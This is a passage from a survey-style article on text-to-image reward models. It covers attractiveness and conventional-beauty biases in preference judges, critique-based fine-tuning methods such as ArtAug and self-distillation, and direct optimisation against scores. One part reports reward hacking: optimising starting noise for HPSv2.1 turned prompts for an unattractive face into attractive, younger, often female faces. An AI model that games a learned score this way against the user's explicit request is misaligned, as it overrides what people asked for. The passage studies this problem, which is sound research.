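People may also prefer a picture because they find the person in it attractive. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, tested this on people before testing the judges. The 47 participants in their analysis each ranked 20 sets of four faces. The instructions described all the faces as AI-generated, but two in each set were real photographs. Some participants ranked the faces by "image fidelity/quality" and others by "aesthetic preference". Everyone then rated how attractive each face was, from 0 to 100.

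The main test compared only the two real photographs in each set, so that a generator's mistakes couldn't affect the result. Participants tended to give the higher rank to the face they found more attractive, whether the instruction mentioned quality (p = 0.0018) or aesthetic preference (p = 0.0006). The effect was stronger with the aesthetic wording (p = 0.028). One weakness is that people rated attractiveness after ranking, so they may have rated a face as attractive because they had just put it first.

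This could distort public leaderboards, which often turn people's choices into Elo ratings. In the Elo system, the winner of each comparison takes points from the loser. Mannering and colleagues used their participants' rankings to simulate a contest between less attractive real faces and more attractive generated ones, with average attractiveness ratings of 34.1 and 67.9. Both sides started at 1,500 points, and over 10,000 simulated runs the generated faces finished 124 points ahead on average. Under the usual Elo formula, that lead means winning about 67% of comparisons. When the real faces were more attractive, they led by only 12 points, though the gap in attractiveness was also much smaller. The team chose these match-ups to show what could happen and didn't measure distortion in any existing leaderboard.

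They then audited the judges by editing 100 face photographs, one feature at a time, to produce 16,000 pictures. The 40 features included "attractive", "young" and "wearing earrings". For each judge, they correlated the strength of an edit with the score. "Attractive" had the strongest correlation of any feature for four preference models: 0.68 for HPSv2.1 (a later version of HPSv2), 0.64 for PickScore, 0.52 for HPSv3 and 0.49 for MPS. For ImageReward, the correlation was 0.30 and disappeared when a language model wrote a specific caption for each face. Mannering and colleagues suggest ImageReward's link may be weaker because its instructions to annotators put less emphasis on personal or aesthetic preference than the other preference models' instructions did. The LAION predictor showed no link with attractiveness, but its scores rose with blond hair and earrings and fell with moustaches,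 which fits its preference for captions that mention women.

Editing a face can also change the quality of the picture, so the team repeated the test on unedited photographs. They used HPSv3, the only one of the five whose training data included real photographs. Its scores correlated moderately with attractiveness (0.35 in each of two collections), which accounts for about 12% of the variation in scores.

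Optimising a generator's pictures for such a score can override the prompt. The team prompted three generators with "a photo of an unattractive face" and used a method called ReNO to adjust the starting noise until HPSv2.1 gave a higher score. A separate network estimated attractiveness on a scale from 0 to 1. For the generator PixArt-α, average attractiveness over 5,000 pictures rose from 0.15 to 0.87 in 20 steps. The HPSv2.1 score rose from 0.284 to 0.348, even though it is supposed to reflect how well a picture matches the prompt. In a smaller test with 300 pictures, 61 faces changed from male to female and 3 from female to male. Nearly all the faces whose apparent age changed became younger.

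The proposed remedy adjusts the score after the judge has produced it. If S is the original score and A the estimated attractiveness, the new score is

Ŝ = S + β₀·A + β₁

The two β values come from minimising

loss = (S − Ŝ)² + λ·I(A; Ŝ)

The first term keeps the new score close to the old one. The second is the mutual information between attractiveness and the new score, which is zero when the two are independent. If β₀ were −2, a face with an attractiveness of 0.9 would lose 1.8 points and a face at 0.3 would lose 0.6. β₁ shifts every score equally, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

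Mannering and colleagues fitted the adjustment on 1,000 pictures from each generator and tested it on 9,000 more. For HPSv3 judging pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correlation between score and attractiveness fell from 0.33 to 0.09. Across all 20 combinations of four judges and five generators, the adjusted correlation was 0.11 or lower. Before the adjustment, the correlation depended on the generator as well as the judge. For HPSv3, it was 0.35 on pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5 but only 0.09 on pictures from the newer FLUX.2. A developer should therefore run this audit on the generator they plan to train.

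The adjustment is easy to apply, but it removes everything in the score that rises and falls with attractiveness. If the more attractive faces are also in sharper focus, it removes some of the credit for focus too. It also relies on a network that matched people's labels of "attractive" or "not attractive" only 81% of the time. The test covered only the scoring of finished pictures, so it doesn't show whether the adjustment would work when the score is used as a reward in training.

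### Prompts that ask for an unconventional look

Some users want a picture that most people would call ugly, badly lit or sad. In *Position*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges recognise such a picture when the prompt asks for it. They started with 300 captions from COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs. Qwen3-VL-235B, a large multimodal model, rewrote each caption to ask for two to four qualities that rating guidelines treat as faults, such as poor lighting or missing detail. Ten generators then made one picture from the original caption and one from the rewritten prompt. A judge passed if it gave the higher score to the picture that fitted the rewritten prompt better.

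HPSv3 did so only 38% of the time, compared with 85% for PickScore and 97% for plain BLIP, which has no training on human preferences. A small network can evidently interpret these prompts, so Guo and colleagues blame the preference training. That explanation is well supported for the judges built on CLIP and BLIP, because all of them did worse than the plain versions. It is less certain for HPSv3, because the comparison doesn't include Qwen2-VL, the model HPSv3 started from.

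Qwen3-VL-235B, the language model that had written the prompts, also supplied the correct answers by deciding which picture in each pair fitted better. Its decisions agreed well with human ratings (kappa of 0.80, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). GPT-5-Chat, which the team used as a second opinion, agreed with Qwen in 85% of pairs. PickScore did so equally often, so this test gives little reason to think it is biased. HPSv3's 38% is far too low to be explained by mistakes in Qwen's answers.

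The team tested emotions separately. They generated happy faces and edited them to look angry, fearful or sad while trying to leave everything else unchanged. Given a prompt that described the negative emotion, HPSv3 scored the edited face higher in 19% of cases for anger, 32% for fear and 44% for sadness. BLIP's figures were 96%, 79% and 95%.

HPSv3 also gives low scores to real art. About 10,000 paintings averaged 5.86, which would have ranked tenth of twelve on its August 2025 leaderboard of image generators. Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.23, while polished AI pictures can reach 10 to 15. These comparisons are weaker evidence than they look, because preference models' scores aren't reliable across different subjects.

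A test with photographs avoids this problem. The team found 2,928 photographs whose blur, grain or odd exposure looked deliberate, and generated a clean picture of the same content for each. They scored both against a description that included the unusual style. HPSv3 rated the clean picture 5.9 points higher on average.

| Judge | Correlation of score with edited attractiveness | Chose the fitting unconventional picture | Chose the angry face when the prompt asked for it |
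|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | not tested | 97% | 96% |
| PickScore | 0.64 | 85% | not tested |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | 76% | 55% |
| MPS | 0.49 | 71% | not tested |
| HPSv2 or 2.1 | 0.68 | 57% | 70% |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | 38% | 19% |

The table combines results from Mannering and colleagues and from Guo and colleagues, and shows that a judge that passes one audit may still fail another. PickScore did best of the preference models on unconventional prompts, but its scores have one of the strongest links with attractive faces. HPSv3, which agrees best with people overall, does worst on both of Guo and colleagues' tests.

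The same differences appear in generators trained with these judges. DanceFlux is a version of FLUX.1 [dev] trained with HPSv2.1 and CLIP scores through DanceGRPO, a reinforcement learning method. In about 64% of cases, the picture it made for the unconventional prompt fitted that prompt no better than its ordinary picture did. To measure how far each generator moved away from conventional beauty when asked, the researchers compared the HPSv3 scores of its two pictures. The score fell by 1.1 points for DanceFlux, 3.2 for FLUX.1 [dev] and 4.4 for FLUX.1 Krea, which Krea trained to its own team's taste. DanceFlux could still produce happy faces, but mostly failed with angry, fearful and sad ones.

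However, FLUX.1 Krea started from a rawer version of FLUX, so its flexibility may come from that starting point rather than from Krea's training. A version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium trained with PickScore showed no significant drop in how often it followed the unconventional prompts (p = 0.57), which is consistent with PickScore's good result as a judge.

### Whether one standard should serve everyone

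These results feed a dispute about whether developers should train generators towards a general standard of beauty at all.

Lee, Millon and colleagues observe in *Krea 2 Technical Report* that users' requests are often short and leave most of the picture open. The generator then has to choose the light, colours and composition. Someone who asks for "a portrait of my grandmother" would probably be annoyed to get motion blur and a green cast. The case for choosing what most people like is that it will disappoint the fewest users, and those who want something else can ask for it.

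People's tastes in images also overlap. Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste*, collected about 70,000 ratings of 5,077 generated pictures, with 15 people rating each one. HPSv3, which uses no information about the individual user, predicted which of two pictures a given person would rate higher 64.3% of the time. A model that also used information about the person reached 66.3%, so most of what these models could predict about a person's taste was shared with other people.

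Guo and colleagues accept that a generator may follow general preferences by default, but they object when those preferences override what the user has explicitly requested. An artist who asks for a harsh, ugly picture about war and gets a handsome one has lost control of the tool, and the result also suggests that the request was wrong. They call this "reversed alignment", because users end up adapting to the model's taste. They argue that only one of their twelve qualities, lack of clarity, could count as a technical flaw, and that photographers use even that on purpose. This answers a defender of the standard who might say that a generator should avoid blur and bad lighting because they are technical flaws.

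Pleasing defaults and obedience to unusual prompts don't seem to conflict, which makes the dispute easier to settle. Google's Nano Banana makes attractive pictures by default, and its HPSv3 score fell by 9.4 points when the prompt asked for an unconventional look, the largest change of any generator in the test. PrefFlux, a version of FLUX.1 [dev] trained to follow complex prompts, stayed close to the original model on most measures. On this evidence, a developer can keep a pleasing default but shouldn't rely on a preference model alone to check whether the picture matches the prompt. An audit with unconventional prompts would show whether a judge is safe to use for assessing both visual appeal and prompt match.

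### Chosen, adjustable and personal tastes

A developer can train a generator towards a particular taste instead of the average. Krea did this for FLUX.1 Krea, which it released in July 2025 with Black Forest Labs, the developer of FLUX. In an explanation quoted in *The Rise of Opinionated Models*, Krea says that large and varied data helps with anatomy, legible text and following the prompt, because these have right answers. Krea argues that aesthetics has no right answer, so a generator trained on a mixture of tastes, such as high-fashion photography and minimalist drawing, ends up with a compromise that suits neither taste.

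Krea wanted to avoid the "AI look" of waxy skin, blurred backgrounds and excessive brightness. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* calls the model "opinionated" and reports, without giving figures, that people liked its pictures about as much as those of FLUX1.1 [pro], a closed model. If so, its distinctive taste didn't reduce its general appeal. With an opinionated model, though, the developer still chooses the style for the user, so people who don't share the developer's taste need a different model.

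Krea has since changed direction. Krea (2026) described the goal for its next model, Krea 2, as something "raw, flexible, unopinionated, and unconstrained". Users can supply reference pictures, mix their styles and set how strongly each one affects the result. Lee and colleagues, who developed the model, also changed how they select training data. They use aesthetic scores only to remove extremely poor pictures, because a filter can wrongly reject deliberately blurred pictures as low quality. But they still fine-tune the model on a small, hand-picked set of attractive images, and their own annotators supply the human comparisons for a later stage. The default look therefore still reflects the company's taste, but users have more ways to change it.

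Separate controls for each quality go further in the same direction. *AttriCtrl* (2025) lets the user set the strength of four attributes, including brightness and detail, as numbers. Numbers allow gradual changes, whereas prompts such as "very bright" change the picture in coarse steps. *AttriCtrl* measures accuracy as the average difference between the requested strength and the strength measured in the finished picture, so the test has a right answer and doesn't require judging whether the picture is beautiful. However, someone has to define and measure every attribute in advance. Guo and colleagues welcome the approach but point out that it covers few attributes and doesn't address deliberate ugliness.

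A personalised judge is meant to learn what each user likes without requiring them to adjust any settings. Maerten and colleagues' model receives the picture, the prompt, details such as the person's age and gender, and a vector of numbers learned from that person's past ratings. A new user has no such vector, so they first rate a small number of pictures. The model averages the vectors that represent those pictures, giving more weight to the ones the user liked, and compares the result with the same average for each existing user. It then blends the learned vectors of the most similar users to create one for the new user. This assumes that a new user's taste resembles a mixture of existing users' tastes, which may not hold for people with unusual tastes.

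The model beat HPSv3 by only two percentage points, and part of that advantage may come from training on the same kind of pictures used in the test. It was also slightly better than HPSv3 at predicting average ratings (68.0% against 67.7%), a task where knowing the individual doesn't help. Still, when the team used the model to rewrite prompts for particular users, those users preferred the resulting pictures to ones optimised for other people.

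In *Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025), one model looks at a few of a user's past choices and writes out likely reasons for them. A second model reads these reasons, works out which criteria matter to this user, and compares two new pictures on those criteria. The user could in principle read and correct the reasons, which isn't possible with a vector of numbers.

Even a personalised judge could penalise an image that follows an explicit request. Someone who nearly always picks bright, polished portraits may need a grim one for a book cover, and a judge that has learned their habits could mark it down just as HPSv3 does.

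## Correcting pictures from a critique and training on the corrections

Besides scoring a picture, an image-understanding model that can write text can mark the places to change and describe what should appear there. The developer can then train the generator on the corrected version. ArtAug, the method behind the redrawn couple by the lake, worked this way in December 2024. Later methods have replaced most of its parts, but a generator that learns a correction may still also learn the tendencies of the model that suggested it.

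### Redrawing inside boxes

The generator, FLUX.1[dev], first makes a picture from the user's prompt. Qwen2-VL-72B then receives the picture, the prompt and an instruction to add details that fit the prompt, mark where they can go, and describe each marked place as if the change had already happened. It returns a list of rectangular boxes with a long description for each.

Duan and colleagues tried six multimodal models on the picture of the couple. Only Qwen2-VL-72B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet met their requirements, which included placing the boxes accurately, and the team chose Qwen because its weights are open. The six models' descriptions were much alike. All of them compared the lake to a mirror, and Gemini and Claude both put dewdrops like "tiny diamonds" on the flowers. This is only one picture, but it suggests that a different general model would have had much the same taste.

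The generator then draws the picture again. At every denoising step it computes one prediction for the whole prompt P and one for each description P_i, and averages them according to location. If M_i is 1 inside box i and 0 outside it, the combined prediction is

v_combined = ( v(P) + Σ v(P_i)·M_i ) / ( 1 + Σ M_i )

with a separate calculation for each position in the latent. Take a position that lies inside the box for the mountains and no other. Suppose the whole prompt gives a velocity of 0.6 there and the description of the mountains gives 1.0. The result is (0.6 + 1.0)/(1 + 1) = 0.8. Outside all the boxes, every M_i is 0 and the result stays at 0.6. If the box for the lake overlaps the mountains and its description gives 0.2, the result in the overlap is (0.6 + 1.0 + 0.2)/3 = 0.6, and the original prompt has only a third of the influence.

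Generators set the layout of a picture in the earliest, noisiest steps. A rewritten prompt changes the prediction everywhere from the first step, so the couple, the lake and the mountains may all move. With boxes, the original prompt still supplies the whole prediction outside them and half of it inside a single box. Each box's description also refers to something already there. The composition can still shift a little, because the network processes the whole latent at every step, so a change inside a box affects later predictions outside it.

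With n descriptions, every step takes n + 1 passes through the network instead of one, so redrawing the couple with four descriptions took five times as much computation as the original picture. The redraw can also look unrealistic, because the generator wasn't trained to work from averaged predictions. Duan and colleagues therefore removed the bad redraws and used the rest as training data.

### Choosing the pairs

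Each round started with about 3,000 prompts from DiffusionDB, a collection of prompts written by real users. Qwen2-VL-72B first cleaned up the ambiguous ones. The team paired each original picture with its redraw and kept the pair only if the redraw had a higher LAION aesthetic score and no lower CLIP similarity to the prompt. Two computer science graduate students then reviewed the remaining pairs, removing sexual, violent, political and racist content and keeping only clear improvements.

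Between 30 and 100 pairs survived each round. Duan and colleagues put the share at 1% to 2%, though 100 out of 3,000 would be just over 3%.

Redraws sometimes lost the meaning of the prompt, especially when the prompt contained words such as "ugly", "dirty" or "bloody". The filters removed those pairs, which kept contradictions between prompt and image out of the training data but probably left few examples of grim pictures done well. The LoRA still affects the images generated from every prompt, including grim ones.

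### Training on the difference

A few dozen pictures are too few for ordinary fine-tuning. The generator would learn the couple, the lake and the camera angle along with the better light. ArtAug uses what Duan and colleagues call differential training, which fits two LoRAs to each pair. They train the first on the original picture X until the generator always produces that picture for its prompt. With this LoRA still in place, they train the second until the generator produces the redraw X′ instead. Then they discard the first and keep the second. With θ for the generator's weights,

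φ₁ = fit(θ, X)

φ₂ = fit(θ + φ₁, X′)

and only φ₂ survives.

Suppose the generator's pictures for a prompt have an average brightness of 50, the original happened to come out at 70, and the redraw is at 75. Training on the redraw alone would push brightness up by 25, but 20 of that is there only because the original happened to be brighter than average. In differential training, φ₁ learns the 20 and φ₂ learns the remaining 5, so adding only φ₂ to the base model raises the average to 55. Changes to a real network don't add up so neatly. φ₂ learned its correction while φ₁ was present, and it may act somewhat differently without it.

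The team trained each LoRA for 400 steps on one picture, with a rank of 4, 8 or 16 set by hand. The pairs are independent, so many computers can work on them at once.

A single φ₂ still reflects peculiarities of its pair, so the team averaged the LoRAs from all the pairs in a round. If the peculiarities are unrelated, their typical size in the average falls with the square root of the number of pairs, so averaging 64 pairs reduces it to an eighth. Anything the pairs have in common stays at full strength, including the better light but also any tendency of the judge that recurs across pictures.

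The team then multiplied the averaged LoRA by a weight α, fused it into the generator and started again with new pictures from the improved model. They compare this to gradient descent, the standard way of training a network, with the averaged LoRA as the gradient, α as the learning rate and the number of pairs as the batch size. The redraws raised the aesthetic score in every round but became increasingly similar to the originals. In the eighth round too few pairs passed the filters, and the team stopped. The method thus has a natural end point, but reaching it means only that redrawing no longer helped by the standards of the LAION predictor, CLIP and two students.

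### Merging LoRAs by concatenation

After several rounds there are several LoRAs, each a product BA, and users want a single file. Adding up the B matrices and the A matrices separately gives the wrong answer. Take two LoRAs of rank 1, with a semicolon marking the start of a new row:

B₁A₁ = [1; 0]·[2 1] = [2 1; 0 0]

B₂A₂ = [1; 1]·[0 3] = [0 3; 0 3]

Together they should change the weights by [2 4; 0 3]. Adding first and multiplying afterwards gives [2; 1]·[2 4] = [4 8; 2 4], because each B also gets multiplied by the other LoRA's A. Concatenation avoids this by placing the B matrices side by side and the A matrices one above the other:

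[1 1; 0 1]·[2 1; 0 3] = [2 4; 0 3]

The result is exact, and the only drawback is that the merged LoRA's rank is the sum of the original ranks, here 2. The merged LoRA works like any other, and a user can combine it with a LoRA for a particular style.

### How much ArtAug improved

Duan and colleagues compared FLUX.1[dev] with and without ArtAug on 10,000 new prompts from DiffusionDB. Twenty people also compared pictures without knowing which model had made them, and could declare a tie.

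| Measure | FLUX.1[dev] | With ArtAug |
|---|---|---|
| LAION aesthetic score | 6.35 | 6.81 |
| Preference according to PickScore | 42.22% | 57.78% |
| Preference according to MPS | 47.52% | 52.48% |
| CLIP similarity (× 100) | 26.92 | 26.97 |
| Votes by people | 39.18% | 45.93% |

The rise in the aesthetic score is weak evidence because the team used the same score to select the training pairs. The steady CLIP similarity is weak evidence for the same reason, since the team filtered out pairs in which it fell. The team did not filter with PickScore or MPS, so the results on those metrics are stronger evidence.

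The votes are the best evidence, and they show a modest improvement. About 15% were ties, and 54% of the rest went to ArtAug. Whether this exceeds chance depends on how many comparisons the 20 people made.

The team also compared differential training with an ordinary LoRA trained on the same filtered data, for the first round only. Differential training had the higher aesthetic score (6.35 against 6.25), CLIP similarity (29.71 against 29.34) and PickScore preference rate (52.85% against 47.15%). MPS showed almost no difference. Both methods used the same learning rate and number of steps, which may not have suited the ordinary LoRA. The comparison also leaves out the base model, so it doesn't show how much the first round improved the pictures.

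The source of the improvement is less clear. The instruction asked for ornament and beautiful light, and Duan and colleagues had revised it through several rounds of testing, so a run with a neutral instruction would have helped to separate the model's preferences from theirs. The LAION filter also introduced its own bias. Duan and colleagues list background blur and soft colour gradients among ArtAug's improvements, which fits the known preferences of the predictor used in that filter.

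ArtAug aims to replace human annotators, but it also relied on two students for manual review. They cost far less than the hundreds of annotators that other methods need, and Duan and colleagues say they kept the review to stay in control of the outcome. Still, at least 96% of the redraws were discarded at some stage. Some failed because of the redrawing or the prompt, so this figure doesn't measure the quality of the critiques alone. But with so much filtering, ArtAug offers little evidence about what happens when a generator learns from an understanding model's suggestions without supervision.

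The team worried that understanding models may be biased towards suggestive pictures. With manual review in place, the average score from NudeNet, a nudity detector, fell from 6.19 to 4.44.

### Selecting instead of redrawing

A year before ArtAug, *DreamSync* (Sun, Fu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) improved a generator without redrawing its pictures. The generator makes eight pictures for each prompt, two image-understanding models pick the best, and the generator trains on that one.

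PaLM 2, a Google language model, wrote 28,250 prompts and an average of 8.5 questions about each, such as how many sheep there are. BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about pictures, answered them for each generated picture, and the share of correct answers measured how faithful the picture was to its prompt. VILA, an aesthetic model, scored how good it looked. For SDXL, a picture had to reach 0.9 on faithfulness and 0.6 on looks. One wrong answer out of nine gives a faithfulness score of 0.89, so most pictures needed every answer to be correct.

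If several pictures for a prompt passed both thresholds, the team kept only the one with the highest VILA score, because keeping them all would have filled the training set with easy prompts. Each round used 10,000 prompts and yielded 2,000 to 3,000 pictures, which was enough for ordinary LoRA training. The training took about four hours on four graphics processors. The team stopped after three rounds because the gains were shrinking.

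On TIFA, a test that also uses questions about the picture, SDXL's score rose from 83.5 to 85.2. Its VILA score rose from 60.9 to 64.3. For the older Stable Diffusion 1.4 the gains were smaller, at 1.0 and 0.3 points. Sun and colleagues also tried each judge alone for one round:

| Pictures selected by | TIFA score | VILA score |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 83.5 | 60.9 |
| Faithfulness only | 84.8 | 61.9 |
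| Looks only | 83.8 | 61.7 |
| Both | 84.7 | 62.8 |

Selecting for faithfulness alone improved the VILA score slightly more than selecting for looks alone. Sun and colleagues suggest that pictures matching their prompts may also be more attractive. Alternatively, further training on the generator's own pictures may help however they are selected. Training on randomly chosen pictures would have tested this.

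The gain in faithfulness is well supported. It remained when the team replaced BLIP-2 with a different model for the evaluation, and when people did the checking. Three raters answered about eight questions for each of 1,060 prompts, and the share of correct details rose from 70.9% to 74.3%. But the wording of the task mattered a great deal. When three of the authors instead chose which picture matched its prompt better, they all agreed on only 42.5% of 200 prompts, and DreamSync scored 50.08 against 49.92 for SDXL.

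Neither study included a question about which picture looked better. The claim that the pictures looked better rests mainly on VILA, which had also selected the training pictures, with some support from a higher ImageReward score. Sun and colleagues noticed that texture and shadows had become worse in some pictures. In one, a bus matched the prompt much better than before, but its shadow was worse.

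Selection can only find what the generator already produces. If one picture in ten is good enough, eight attempts will include a good one 57% of the time, but if only one in a thousand is, the chance falls below 1%. Revision can produce pictures that the generator would rarely make in a single attempt, since each version builds on the last. *A Vision Check-up for Language Models* (Sharma, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches on drawings that language models made by writing computer code. The researchers repeatedly showed GPT-3.5 its own code and asked how it could do better. Twenty rounds of this beat the best of 20 independent attempts, judged by how highly CLIP ranked the right caption, and brought GPT-3.5 close to the stronger GPT-4. GPT-3.5 worked from the code alone and never saw the drawings. The same advantage may not hold for photographic pictures.

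Sun and colleagues suggested drawing boxes around the mistakes as a next step for DreamSync. At about the same time, Gordon, Bitton and colleagues (2023), in *Mismatch Quest*, trained models to draw such boxes and explain the mistakes in writing. They made three million training examples, mostly by having PaLM 2 change a detail in a correct caption, such as "blue liquid" to "red liquid", so they knew the mistake and its location in advance. A manual check of 300 examples found that 91% were sound. There is no equally easy way to make examples of ugliness, because changing one word in a caption doesn't make a beautiful picture ugly.

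### Critique loops since 2025

Much of the newer work leaves the generator unchanged and runs the critique whenever someone requests a picture. *Iterative Refinement Improves Compositional Image Generation* (2026), for instance, connects a critic to a generator and an image editor without any training. *VisionDirector* (2025) adds a planner that splits a long request into separate goals and a verifier that checks each one.

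Any such loop needs a rule for rejecting bad revisions. *CRAFT* (2025) accepts a new picture only if it scores higher than the best one so far on a list of questions, and stops once the picture meets the criteria. *CritiFusion* (2025) redraws the picture from a critique and blends the result with the original. These loops need extra computation for every picture, as ArtAug's redrawing did. They are mostly meant to satisfy the prompt, and it is easier to tell when to stop by checking a question such as "are there four monkeys?" than by judging beauty.

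Other researchers train models that both understand and generate images. *IntroSVG* (2026) does this for vector graphics, which are drawings stored as code. A single model writes the code, criticises the rendered drawing and revises the code up to three times. Unlike GPT-3.5 in the earlier experiment, it bases its criticism on the picture itself.

Wu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *UniEvo-VL*, train critiques into Qwen-Image-2512, whose text encoder is already a multimodal language model. A separate, fixed model from the same Qwen family criticises each picture and writes a revised prompt. Two copies of the generator then process the same noisy pictures, which come from the generator's own attempts. One copy, the student, receives the user's prompt c. The other, the teacher, receives the revised prompt r, and training reduces the squared difference between their predictions:

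loss = ( v_student(c) − v_teacher(r) )²

The student learns to respond to the short prompt as it would to the improved one. This technique, called self-distillation, needs neither a corrected picture to copy nor a separate LoRA for every pair.

In one version, the generator first makes a picture from the revised prompt, and the prompt enters training only if the critic accepts that picture. On GenEval2, a benchmark of complicated prompts scored from 0 to 100, training with this check raised the score from 32.6 to 35.1, while training without it lowered the score to 32.4. With a stronger critic, GPT-5.6-Luna, the score reached 35.5 even without the check.

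The experiment also measures how much of a critique's benefit remains after training. The table compares the original and trained generators, each with and without one round of revision at the time of use. Gemini rated the visual quality.

| Measure | Base | Base, revised | Trained | Trained, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval (0–1) | 0.748 | 0.826 | 0.818 | 0.848 |
| GenEval2 (0–100) | 31.9 | 42.5 | 35.1 | 46.2 |
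| Visual quality, GenEval (0–10) | 8.47 | 8.92 | 8.71 | 8.87 |
| Visual quality, GenEval2 (0–10) | 6.53 | 7.09 | 7.11 | 7.65 |

Training raised the base model's score by about nine tenths as much as revision did on GenEval, but by only three tenths as much on GenEval2, a harder benchmark. Visual quality rose as much from training as from revision on GenEval2, but about half as much on GenEval. The trained model can therefore do without the judge on simple requests, but a critique still helps on difficult ones if the developer can accept the extra time.

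The training also lowered scores by 1 to 4 points out of 100 on prompts that the base model already handled well. The training data excluded pictures that the critic accepted, so training did not directly reinforce what the generator was already doing right.

### Learning the correction without the style

A prompt revised to fix a mistake usually changes other things too. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in which someone asks for "four brown monkeys" and gets three. The critic's new prompt restores the number but also puts the monkeys on a mossy log in golden sunset light. Across the paper's experiments, the critic more than doubled the length of a typical prompt and, in 59% to 74% of revisions, added a setting or lighting that nobody had requested.

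Self-distillation teaches the generator all of this. To measure the effect, Li and colleagues told the critic to put warm sunset light into every revision while still diagnosing mistakes correctly. They then trained three generators with ordinary self-distillation, and the share of test prompts that produced sunset light rose from between 1.4% and 2.7% to above 80% for all three. When they told the critic to rewrite less, using the more restrained rules from UniEvo-VL, sunset light still spread to 75.5% of one generator's pictures.

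Correcting only the wrong words isn't possible either. The user's prompt already asks for four monkeys, so the "corrected" prompt would be identical and there would be nothing to learn. The team's solution, Hindsight Twins, has the critic write its new prompt as a template with a gap where the mistake was. Filling the gap with "four" gives the revised prompt r. Filling it with "three" gives its twin r̃, which describes the faulty picture in the same words, mossy log included. The generator then learns only from the difference:

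target = v(c) + λ·2s·[ v(r) − v(r̃) ]

Here s is the noise level, and λ sets the strength of the correction. The factor 2s gives more weight to the noisy steps, when the layout forms.

Suppose that at one position v(c) is 0.5, v(r) is 1.3 and v(r̃) is 1.2. Ordinary self-distillation would raise the prediction by 0.8, but 0.7 of that comes from the log and the sunset, which both twins share, and only 0.1 comes from the correction. At s = 0.75 and λ = 2, the target is 0.5 + 2 × 1.5 × 0.1 = 0.8. The log and the sunset cancel out, so the team can amplify the correction without amplifying the style.

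Some unintended influence remains because a text encoder lets each word affect the vectors of the others, so changing "four" to "three" also slightly alters the vectors for "sunset". The team therefore copies the vectors for the surrounding words from one twin to the other. In a test on one generator, this reduced the share of sunset pictures from 4.7% to 2.0%.

With the full method, sunset light stayed between 1.2% and 2.4% for all three generators, about where it started. On GenEval2 prompts not used in training, and with the normal critic, Qwen-Image-2512 improved from 33.9 to 45.3 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 19.6 to 30.7. The smaller FLUX.2-klein gained only 1.9 points. Training for twelve rounds did not harm Qwen-Image-2512. A rival method also subtracts a description of the faulty picture, but in the user's words, and it lost 5.5 points between its best result and the last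 round.

Two further tests show that a critic's small, consistent habit can change the pictures more than a large number of random errors. In one, the team replaced half of the critiques with critiques of other pictures. The score for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium fell only from 30.9 to 28.4, because unrelated mistakes largely cancel out. In the other, they deliberately put the critic's style back into the training target. The normal critic had mentioned warm light in 4.5% of its revisions, but in one run 25.9% of the trained generator's pictures had sunset light.

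This result is awkward for methods like ArtAug. When a picture shows the wrong number of monkeys, the correct number can be filled into a template. The picture of the couple contained no mistake, and the correction consisted only of the lace, the snow and the glow. Removing the judge's style would leave nothing to learn, while averaging over many pairs preserves any change the judge makes every time. A developer who uses critiques to improve how pictures look therefore has to decide which of these changes to keep, preferably by showing people pictures with and without them.

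## Training the generator directly against a score

ArtAug, DreamSync and self-distillation give the generator something to imitate, either a better picture or a better prompt. A developer can also do without examples and train the generator to raise the judge's score. If r(x, c) is the score of picture x for prompt c, the aim is to maximise

J = average of r(x, c) over many prompts and starting noises

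It is hard to work out how to change the generator's weights to raise the score, because the generator takes dozens of denoising steps to produce a picture. Developers have four main ways to train it. They can pass the score's gradient back through the steps, make the random choices that led to high scores more likely, train on ranked pairs of pictures, or weight the ordinary training loss by the score. They can also leave the weights unchanged and search for a high-scoring picture for each prompt.

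### Searching without training

The simplest search is best-of-n selection. The generator makes n pictures, the judge scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. The method works with any judge that can rank the pictures.

Xu and colleagues, who developed ImageReward, tested this on prompts with 9, 25 or 64 pictures each. Several scoring models each selected their top three pictures for every prompt, and three annotators ranked the selections. ImageReward's selections beat random ones 77.1% of the time, compared with 69.8% for the LAION predictor's and 69.3% for plain CLIP's.

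Generating more pictures to choose from raises the best score by less and less. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of 4 pictures scores on average 1.0 standard deviation above the mean, the best of 16 scores 1.8 above, and the best of 64 scores 2.3 above. Each step takes four times as much computation as the one before.

Starting-noise optimisation searches more deliberately. The starting noise determines much of the finished picture, so the developer treats it as something to adjust:

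noise ← noise + η·(gradient of r with respect to the noise)

The generator makes a picture, the judge scores it, the gradient shows how to change the noise, and the cycle repeats after a small step in that direction. An early version, DOODL, passes the gradient back through the whole denoising process. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) point out in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* that DOODL is slow to use because the search has to start again for every prompt and every judge. ReNO, the method that Mannering and colleagues used on faces, shortens the cycle by using generators that finish a picture in one step.

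Reward hacking can happen even when the generator's weights stay fixed. In the test on faces, 20 steps of ReNO turned "an unattractive face" into an attractive one. Best-of-n selection is safer, because it can only return pictures the generator would have made anyway.

### Passing the judge's gradient back

A program can backpropagate the gradient of the judge's score from the pixels, through the autoencoder and the denoising steps, to the generator's weights. It then changes each weight slightly in the direction that raises the score.

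Memory is the first obstacle, because the calculation needs the intermediate results of every step. Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*, estimate that 50 steps of Stable Diffusion would take about a terabyte. Training only a LoRA halves the memory needed. Gradient checkpointing, which stores a few of the results and recomputes the others when needed, brings it down to 15 gigabytes, which fits on a single graphics processor.

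Xu and colleagues' method, Reward Feedback Learning (ReFL), avoids most of the problem by passing the gradient through just one step. To find out when a picture becomes good enough to judge, they first had the generator predict the finished picture in a single jump at each of 40 denoising steps, and scored each prediction with ImageReward. All the scores were low up to step 15, but from about step 30 good and bad pictures were generally distinguishable.

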